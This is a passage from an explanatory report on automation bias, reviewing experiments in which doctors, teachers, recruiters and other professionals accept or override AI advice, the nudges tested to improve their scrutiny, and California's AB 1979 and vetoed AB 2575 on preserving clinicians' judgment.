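Testing whether wrong advice is worse than none would require a further group with no advice, because the 14-point gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. In the altered cases, the physicians' average reasoning score works out at about 62%, well above the 43% that physicians without AI scored in the earlier trial. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so this comparison doesn't show that wrong advice was harmless, but it gives no grounds for assuming the physicians would have done better alone.

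It is also unclear how much the fluent prose matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Large effects can occur without such language. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, only a category on the scale, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This experiment had no human adviser for comparison either.

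### A traffic light beside the advice

In June 2026 the same team posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). It tested a warning designed to make physicians examine doubtful advice more closely. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained errors in three of the six cases, and only one group saw the warning.

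The warning showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel. Beside each recommendation, it showed a percentage and a coloured light based on three language models' confidence ratings that the recommendation was right. A registration under the same title by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generated the recommendations, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

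The light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were fully confident. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The first trial compared altered advice with sound advice, while the second gave everyone the same mixture of both, from a newer model. The results therefore don't show that the warning recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

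The warning's accuracy figure and light always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure may have been a poor guide on its own, because ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half of the trial's cases and any figure above 50% overstated its reliability in them. The light could at least flag the cases that needed attention.

### Restored judgment or a second machine to trust

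A physician who sees a red light could re-engage with the case by going back to the patient's symptoms and test results, working out what is wrong with the advice, and reaching her own diagnosis. She could also just reject the advice when the light is red and accept it when the light is green, which would mean trusting the light instead of ChatGPT.

The scoring gives some reason to think the physicians did more than follow the colours. Rejecting ChatGPT's diagnosis would have earned few marks by itself, because physicians also had to offer a better one, with evidence for and against it. But the trial's abstract gives a single average for all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the three altered ones. If all of it did, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. Some of the gain could have come from physicians copying sound advice more readily when the light was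 favourable.

A better test would include some incorrect lights. Researchers could show red beside some sound recommendations and green beside some altered ones, then compare the results with those of physicians who saw no light. Physicians who had regained their own judgment would catch about as many errors under a false green light as they would with no light. If they caught fewer, the light would be another source of automation bias.

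Checking models will most often all endorse a wrong recommendation when they share a mistake. Suppose the advising model makes 100 errors and each of three checking models misses 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same error only about three times (0.3³ × 100). But if they have all learned the same outdated treatment guideline, for example, they might have 20 of their 30 misses in common, so all three would miss at least 20 of the same errors. Each model would be as accurate as before, but a physician would see at least 20 wrong recommendations endorsed by all three.

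Averaging can also hide disagreement between models. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests is 85%. If two models have 100% confidence in a recommendation and the third has 60%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange. The light would turn red only if the third model's confidence fell below 55%. Showing the physician each model's rating would reveal the disagreement but give her more to read.

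The trial may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it did not make. In ordinary use it would be checking its own, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could easily lead it to approve that diagnosis.

A second model can be a useful check, but it is given the same description of the patient as the first, so neither has information about a symptom the description leaves out. A physician with a real patient can get independent information by asking another question or repeating an examination, much as Allegheny's screeners got it from the hotline call. The physicians in the trial could not do this because they worked from written cases.

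### Paying people to catch the AI's mistakes

An alternative to warning people when to look harder is to give them a stronger reason to do so. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in the last of three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They studied what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

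The participants, who were not selected for any profession, answered seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen might cost $5.50 together, with the notebook costing $5 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 50 cents, but it costs 25 cents. An optional chatbot, based on GPT-4o, followed hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

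In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. People with access opened the chatbot for only about half the puzzles. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how much they deferred to the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-percentage-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Like the first Pakistani trial, this study is open to the objection that nobody received the same wrong answers from a person.

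In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's right answers, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
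| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on one puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The detection rate more than doubled while the wrongful override rate fell, so feedback made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Distrust alone would have made them reject more of the right answers too. Cognitive forcing in the food experiment, by contrast, seems to have made people less willing to take any advice.

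This improvement means that overriding can reduce total errors even with more accurate tools. At the rates without a bonus, people's overrides could do so only if the AI was wrong more than about 38% of the time. With the bonus and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because people who rejected a wrong answer sometimes gave another wrong one. If a tool is wrong in only one case out of 20, people's overrides would still add more errors than they corrected, unless people became more selective as the tool's errors became rarer.

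Even with the bonus and feedback, people accepted most of the wrong answers. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with the bonus, compared with having no chatbot. The larger drop in the bonus group could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the drop got smaller. The bonus and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles whether or not they had the chatbot.

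Shaw and Nave changed the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show whether either would work alone. An employer could copy the bonus more easily than the feedback, because professionals such as bail judges and radiologists often don't find out whether they were right. An employer that doesn't know which decisions were right may reward whatever it can count, as NaviHealth did with its length-of-stay target.

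### Time pressure on puzzles and tumour samples

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time did (72% compared with 75%). But across all three experiments combined, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time. They rejected its answer and still got the puzzle wrong 14% of the time. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of this result.

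Pathologists showed a similar pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The advice came from image-recognition software, not a language model. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, assessed the same images with the software's estimates. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

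Laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because a common DNA test can miss a mutation below that level. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate, made alone, was right but the second, made with wrong advice from the software, was wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. With so few cases, the researchers could have missed a rise or fall of up to about four percentage points.

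The mistakes were larger under time pressure. In those 19 cases, the experts' estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the true share, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Errors can grow without becoming more frequent because an estimate can cross the 25% line by a little or a lot. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference in size for significance. The averages and spreads they report give a rough 95% interval of −4 to 21 points for the 8.4-point difference, so it could easily be chance.

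There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the software when they had less time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this explains the larger mistakes, but the average increase is too small to do so alone. If an expert's first estimate is 20% and the software's is 70%, giving the software 0.06 more weight moves the answer by only three points. In those 19 cases, the experts must have either relied on the software much more than usual or made larger mistakes for some other reason.

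The experts relied more on the software under time pressure, but it still reduced their average error. Without the software, the countdown raised their average error on all images from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the software, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with the countdown. A department that is short of time could therefore reduce its average error by using the software and still make some serious mistakes because of it.

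A ten-second timer is also an imperfect substitute for the pressure of a busy department, which comes from the number of samples waiting. That number depends partly on staffing, which the employer controls. The timer doesn't reproduce the fatigue of working this way for hours, which may matter more than the seconds available for each image.

Experts with more years in the field relied less on the software, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This would have protected them from some of its errors, but it could also have led them to disregard some good advice, since the software was highly accurate on about half the images.

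## Recruiters, lenders and graders facing unfair recommendations

A physician who doubts ChatGPT's diagnosis still shares its designers' goal of a correct diagnosis. A recruiter, however, may think a ranking is unfair to some applicants even if it predicts well who will do the job. In the largest experiment on whether this ethical tension makes professionals look at a case again, those who knew their tool was discriminatory followed it as often as others followed a fair one.

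### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a trust game, in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back. Recruiters tried to hire the people who had solved the most sums, and lenders tried to pick those who had paid back the most. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

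The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers showed users how much each characteristic counted. They also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

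Professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. The AIs had learned from the same 528 applicants they graded, so their advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

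Even weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men with similar characteristics. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. To see how weak influence can reverse a preference, suppose recruiters choose the woman in 52 of 100 evenly matched pairs. If the AI switches their choice from the woman to the man in only four pairs, they choose the man in 52.

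The result suggests that warning people about discrimination may not make them resist it. But reliance on both AIs was so low that a warning had little room to reduce it further. No group used the generic AI without the warning, so professionals might have followed it more if they hadn't been warned. They also had a financial reason to accept its advice, as many employees do.

Before choosing, slightly more than half of the professionals had said they preferred men and 60% that they preferred Germans, though Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices as much with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. That seems right, but the AI didn't make the problem worse. The researchers had worried that a prejudiced person might use a fair score as a baseline to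 discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

People in another experiment followed biased advice much more readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 participants screen résumés for 16 occupations, choosing three of five candidates for interview each time. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally when they had no AI or when its recommendations favoured neither group. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even by recommendations they thought were poor.

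The gap between the two experiments could come from how much the candidates differed. Wilson and colleagues made the résumés similar in quality, so participants had little besides the recommendation to tell the candidates apart. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview score, and could choose on those grounds without thinking about the AI. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the radiologists and call screeners who relied on evidence from outside the tool.

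### Company interest and missing rules

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and group discussions afterwards. They distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but they saw their job as representing their employer's point of view, and none showed willingness to challenge company guidelines. When their own view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, add that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it suits the organisation's norms and goals.

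Bandura distinguishes a sense of duty to one's employer from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A recruiter who feels this duty may notice an unfair ranking and still leave it alone.

The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. Without it, a recruiter who rejects a recommendation as unfair has to defend both her reading of the case and her right to consider fairness. The volunteers complained that they seldom learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well.

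These interviews can't explain why the 1,411 professionals chose as they did. Volunteers may be unusually interested in the subject, and the experiment involved no employer, only the participants' own pay. The interviews are better evidence of how such people think about their ordinary work.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend guidelines for overriding recommendations, a way for staff to justify their overrides, and regular data on each decision-maker's results and biases. Requiring a justification only for overrides could discourage staff from overriding, as Allegheny County's form did. Asking staff to explain a random sample of all decisions would avoid this.

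### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

The trials with physicians in Pakistan left open whether people defer to AI in particular or to wrong advice from anyone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by giving 1,339 Greek teachers the same wrong grades, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh when four answers were right and the work deserved an 8, and too generous when only one was right and the work deserved a 2.

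The teachers then gave their own grade. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between that grade and the deserved one. If the work deserves an 8, a teacher who gives it a 7 or a 9 has a gap of one point.

| | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved 8, given 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
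| Deserved 2, given 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's main finding is that when the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the error remaining after teachers' review by 22%. This figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the 1.38 points that remained when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The main measure is how much error remained, not how many teachers let the AI's grade stand. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says the AI label reduced the likelihood of correction, but a teacher who raised the grade from 5 to 6 had corrected it a little.

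Teachers left roughly half of the three-point error in place whichever label the suggested grade carried, so most of the remaining unfairness had nothing to do with AI. No group marked the work without a suggested grade, so some of the unfairness may not have come from the suggestion either.

Press accounts report that teachers corrected generous grades equally well under either label, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the interval in the second row includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and generous grades. Under both labels, teachers also left larger errors in place when the grade was too generous, so they seem to have been more willing to raise a mark than to lower it.

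It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and that this explains most of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the grade was harsh. The explanation can't be right as stated unless adjusting for teachers' characteristics reverses those ratings. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

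The teachers had moral doubts about AI grading in general, rating its ethical acceptability at −1.3 on average on a scale from −5 to 5. Three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral blind spots, mainly AI's inability to take account of a student's circumstances. Yet these doubts did not protect students from the harsh grade. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that distrust did not make teachers more vigilant. The published averages don't show whether the most doubtful teachers corrected more than the rest, so a strong objection might still have helped.

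The effect appeared larger among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. Wrong grades were also unusually easy to spot here because teachers could check them using only the list of right and wrong answers, which they would not have when marking essays.

### Admissions readers and a changing score

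A recommendation can also be unfair because it is arbitrary. Two equally accurate models can give the same applicant different scores, and it would be hard to justify rejecting her because the university happened to use the one that scored her lower. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this happens, using 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university.

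The university had stopped relying on standardised tests during the pandemic while applications rose. It introduced a score from 1 to 10, based on earlier admissions decisions, to help readers find strong applicants they might otherwise overlook. Because the researchers could not ethically give some applicants falsely low scores, they trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two, then showed readers one model's score at random. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and those scores were two points apart on average.

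When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose readers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose readers saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points). Lee and colleagues conclude that the score displayed made little difference to decisions. But admission rates were so low that a difference at the top of that interval would mean the higher score improved applicants' chances by more than a quarter.

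If readers were responding to the score, larger disagreements between scores should have had larger effects. The paper reports no consistent pattern, although some of the effects in its breakdown are printed with the wrong sign. According to the admission rates beside them, when the scores were three steps apart, the university admitted 4.0% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. At five steps apart, it admitted 0.4% with the higher score and 4.7% with the lower. No sensible use of the score would make a higher one help applicants at three steps and harm them at five, so the breakdown is weak evidence, but it makes the overall result look less clear-cut.

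Several features of the office may have kept the score's influence small. Readers had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The university presented the score as a rough guide for directing attention, never used it as a cut-off and expected experienced staff to use their discretion. NaviHealth's coordinators, by contrast, had a target tied to the software's prediction. The experiment varied only the score, so it can't show which of these features mattered.

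It also doesn't show that readers had gone back to relying on their own judgment. They may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it while treating small differences as unimportant. They saw only one score, so they couldn't have known that another model gave a different one. The experiment can't show whether readers corrected a bias that both models shared. Both learned from past admissions decisions, so if those decisions disadvantaged poorer applicants, switching between the models wouldn't remove the disadvantage.

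### Practising moral judgment in a group

If a fairness concern often fails to change a decision, one remedy is to train the people who have it. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried this with three groups in 2024. They define a moral exercise as a structured activity for developing ethical judgment, an idea they borrowed from early monastic communities, whose members made decisions together by listening closely to one another. The exercise has participants practice moral judgment rather than teaching them which answer is right. It draws on virtue ethics, the view that people become good at moral judgment through practice, as with any other skill.

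The first group, 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, spent half a day on an AI assistant that the company was testing for internal use. Each person wrote down the risks they saw and picked the most serious, then did the same with recommendations. They sat in a circle and read their choices aloud without explaining them, while the others took notes by hand. Each person then picked a recommendation from someone else's list. Small groups then discussed and ranked the results, taking care to keep unusual ideas that only one person had raised.

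Twenty people at a research workshop and 15 university students did a 90-minute version about an AI tutor, without the final group discussion.

The employees rated the exercise an average of 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection, and all of them fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They worried that the assistant might give out-of-date information and that colleagues might stop talking to each other. The company used a report of their recommendations in developing the software. One student said they would have put sustainability first if deciding alone, but the group had settled on privacy.

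Some of the observations were less encouraging. The researchers at the workshop tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which Crafa and Scantamburlo took as a sign that they were less personally involved. Some employees thought that reading in turn gave everyone an equal voice, but others were uneasy about speaking in front of more senior colleagues. One employee, who had hoped to question how the company did things, wrote that ethical ways of working are "often at odds with the way we do business". The European recruiters and lenders described the same conflict, which an afternoon of listening doesn't remove.

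The pilots can't show whether the exercise changes how people treat recommendations, because no participant had a recommendation to accept or reject. Participants discussed whether and how to use an AI system, which is a different task from noticing that it has treated one applicant unfairly. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's judgment before and after the exercise. Participants gave their ratings when they had just spent half a day with the researchers, who also moderated the sessions. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on participants is difficult to measure.

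Wilson and colleagues' résumé study shows what a proper test might look like. Participants took an implicit association test either before or after screening résumés. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations between groups and ideas. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. This increase was not always a correction, because some of the AI recommendations already favoured those candidates. One of the researchers, Aylin Caliskan, warns in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) against placing all the responsibility on people who use AI.

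Researchers could test moral exercises by randomly assigning staff to either the exercise or an ordinary meeting. Some weeks later, both groups would review the same files, some with fair recommendations and some with unfair ones. If the exercise worked, the staff who had done it would override more of the unfair recommendations than the other group, but no more of the fair ones.

### When an override corrects unfairness

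The same values can correct one tool's recommendations and distort another's. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a recruiter who favoured women would partly offset the generic AI's preference for men but add a bias to the fair AI's recommendations. To know whether she is correcting a recommendation when she overrides it, she has to know what is wrong with it as well as what she cares about.

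Suppose a tool wrongly takes five points off every woman's score, and a company interviews everyone who reaches 70. A woman who deserves 72 gets 67 and no interview. A recruiter who adds five points to every woman's score corrects the error. If she adds them only for women whose careers resemble her own, the others are still at a disadvantage. If she adds ten to every woman's score, a woman who deserves 66 will get an interview and a man who deserves 69 will not.

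A recruiter can rarely know that the deduction is five points. The company can estimate it by testing the tool on many applicants, and should then fix the tool rather than rely on each recruiter to correct for it. Individual overrides are more useful when the tool has missed or misread facts about one person. Allegheny's call screeners had such facts when they discounted records that reflected a family's poverty, which helped keep the racial gap in investigations from widening. Bail judges who became harsher towards non-white defendants after an unrelated violent case had no such facts about those defendants.

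Some values-based overrides are meant to prevent a recommendation's consequences rather than correct it. A Greek teacher asked how to grade a girl from Egypt whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Giving her a higher grade might be right, but it wouldn't make the grade a better measure of her work, and it would count as an error in the grading fairness gap. A school could handle such cases more openly by letting teachers argue that a pupil should move up despite a low mark. Otherwise the girl's future depends on whether her teacher knows about her family and is willing to raise the grade.

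The European professionals thought they were better than AI at judging soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise suggest that overrides should rest on things only a human can judge. This makes sense when the quality matters for the job and the tool can't observe it. But relying on such judgments can also conceal prejudice, since a recruiter who prefers people like herself may sincerely believe that they interview better.

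A company can check for bias in recruiters' overrides by comparing them across groups. If recruiters reinstate 30 of 200 men rejected by a tool but only 15 of 200 women, they may be favouring men, or the men may have given better interviews. The company could test this by giving recruiters copies of the same files with the applicants' sexes swapped. If they still reinstate the same files, they are responding to something in the applications. If they now reinstate mostly the files with men's names, their overrides are adding their own bias.

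## Laws and union contracts that protect professional judgment

The European recruiters and lenders wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and few people can write such rules for themselves. In health care, California's AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to preserve clinicians' ability to use their own judgment. It doesn't specify how much time clinicians must have, and it doesn't expressly forbid punishing one who disagrees with the software. Mia Bonta, who chairs the state Assembly's health committee, wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

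### What AB 1979 requires

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, group practices and solo physicians. They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. The duty covers AI that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It protects nurses and other licensed staff as well as physicians.

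The law also bars hospitals from letting AI perform, on its own, clinical tasks legally reserved for licensed professionals, and from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in those tasks. Appointment booking, reminders and paperwork that needs no professional judgment are exempt.

These duties don't apply to insurers or to the companies that make the software. AB 1979 would therefore not have helped NaviHealth's coordinators, whose employer managed care on behalf of insurers.

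The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital might make sure the software allows overrides, schedule enough time for staff to look at the patient's record, and tell them in writing that they may override the software. A licensing board or court would have to decide whether that was enough.

Lawyers already describe the duty differently. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises it as ensuring that a provider exercises independent judgment, under a heading that says the clinician makes the final call. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes it as preserving the provider's ability to exercise that judgment, which is closer to the law's text. The difference matters because a physician who approves every suggestion unread still has the ability to judge but hasn't used it.

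### How the bill shrank

Earlier drafts asked for much more.

| Version | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires professional judgment |
| 9 April | No AI to replace professional judgment |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on AI output, and a licensed professional must exercise independent judgment when approving one |
| 2 July | Reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the ability to exercise independent judgment |
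| Signed law | The same duty, without the July draft's penalties for facilities and clinics |

The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a March draft that would have barred hospitals from using AI even to help a nurse assess a patient. The draft also classed violations as unfair competition, which would have given people another way to sue.

The April ban on "replacing" judgment was narrower but hard to interpret. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, objected that the ban would rule out tools that physicians supervised directly. The objection was reasonable, because software that warns of a patient's decline does some of the judging, and nobody could say when it had replaced the nurse's judgment. The committee instead proposed the wording about decisions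 based "solely" on AI.

The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that later amendments deleted that wording too, so that the professional had to retain the ability to exercise judgment but no longer had to exercise it.

The last change concerned enforcement. Under the licensing law that the earlier drafts relied on, a health facility's wilful or repeated violations could bring a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. The signed law puts the main duty on the employer but names no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps. The clearest threat of enforcement is against physicians, whose violations fall under the state's medical boards. Licensing boards can also seek court orders against unlicensed practice. The law leaves other legal remedies in place, so hospitals are not immune.

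### Review time and batch approval

AB 1979 sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation and doesn't mention approving recommendations in batches. Objections to the April draft may explain why lawmakers avoided such detail. In the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), a coalition that included health plans, the hospital and insurance group Kaiser Permanente and the records-software company Epic warned that its members would lose productivity and need new audits and paperwork to show independent judgment. A minimum review time would have added to both complaints. It would also be hard to set, since a clinician may need five seconds for an allergy alert and ten minutes for a scan.

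Suppose software drafts 40 changes to patients' treatment, and a physician approves them all with one click after two minutes, an average of three seconds each. The April draft would have required the hospital to show that she exercised independent judgment in approving them, but under the signed law the hospital can answer that she was free to open any of the 40 files.

A nurse or patient could reply that a physician with only two minutes has lost the ability to judge 40 cases, whatever options the software gives her. They could also argue that the AI was in effect performing a licensed task on its own. Both arguments are plausible, but the text doesn't settle them, and the law has not taken effect yet.

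Bonta's own evidence suggests that the ability to disagree with AI may not be enough. She cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They gave their own diagnoses, so they could already disagree with the AI, which is the ability her law protects. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76–78% with a well-designed model and 62% with a biased one. Explanations of the AI's output didn't solve the problem. Bonta took this to mean that having a human in the loop won't solve every problem.

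### Nurses, physicians, hospitals and technology companies

The nurses' union wanted a "human in command", meaning that the clinician makes the decision instead of signing off on one made by AI. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's president, Sandy Reding, said that employers wanted machines to overrule nurses and wanted nurses to keep quiet about it. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that nurses picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI the week after the legislature passed AB 1979. Reserving clinical tasks for licensed people protects their jobs as well as their judgment, and labour leaders said they wanted both.

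Physicians' groups were warier of the bill. The California Medical Association opposed the April version, but in August the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) no longer listed it as an opponent. The analysis still listed the state's radiological society, which opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The board, which will enforce physicians' compliance with the law, stayed neutral.

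The California Hospital Association first took the same position as the radiologists but later became neutral, according to its bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). Perhaps the hospitals found the final wording clearer or concluded that it required little of them.

Technology companies said the bill's definition of AI would include widely used tools already covered by other rules. Epic and its allies expected to have to review, redesign or disable features throughout hospitals' record systems. Later drafts addressed some of these objections by dropping the ban on replacing judgment and excluding functions such as scheduling. Epic and the industry group TechNet were still listed as opponents in August.

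### The vetoed right to disagree

The final text of AB 2575, which the nurses' union also sponsored, would have barred employers from retaliating against a direct patient care worker "based solely on" the worker's decision to override an AI's output or rely on it (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). The worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated and penalised the employer. An employer could not have defended itself by citing a policy that required staff to accept the software's output.

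Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. To avoid the second problem, the bill didn't require the commissioner to rule on whether the worker had met those standards. But if a hospital said it had punished a nurse for carelessness, the commissioner would have found it hard to judge that explanation without knowing what careful practice looked like.

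The "solely" test was a weakness, though mostly for nurses. An employer could have defeated many complaints by finding a second reason for the punishment. NaviHealth's Amber Lynch, for example, had missed paperwork deadlines as well as her length-of-stay target. The test would have protected more people if the override only had to contribute to the punishment.

AB 2575 left clinicians with a duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for a careless override, but not merely because a reasonable override turned out badly. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* says the bill would have stopped hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed", which is true only if the override was reasonable.

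AB 2575 would also have limited the defenses available to an AI system's developer, or the hospital that deployed it, if the system harmed a patient. They could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause", a later event that clears an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but they could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. This part didn't apply to malpractice suits against clinicians, so it would have done more to keep developers and hospitals open to liability than to protect clinicians from it.

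An earlier version would also have required hospitals to give staff information about each tool, including a notice that staff could override it (California Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026). The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly for auditing tools and getting details from their makers. Lawmakers dropped those duties before the final vote. The veto was the second for a bill of this type. The first, in 2022, was of a bill on health technology and workers' rights (LegiScan, *CA AB858*, 2022).

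### Psychotherapy, bias and dismissals

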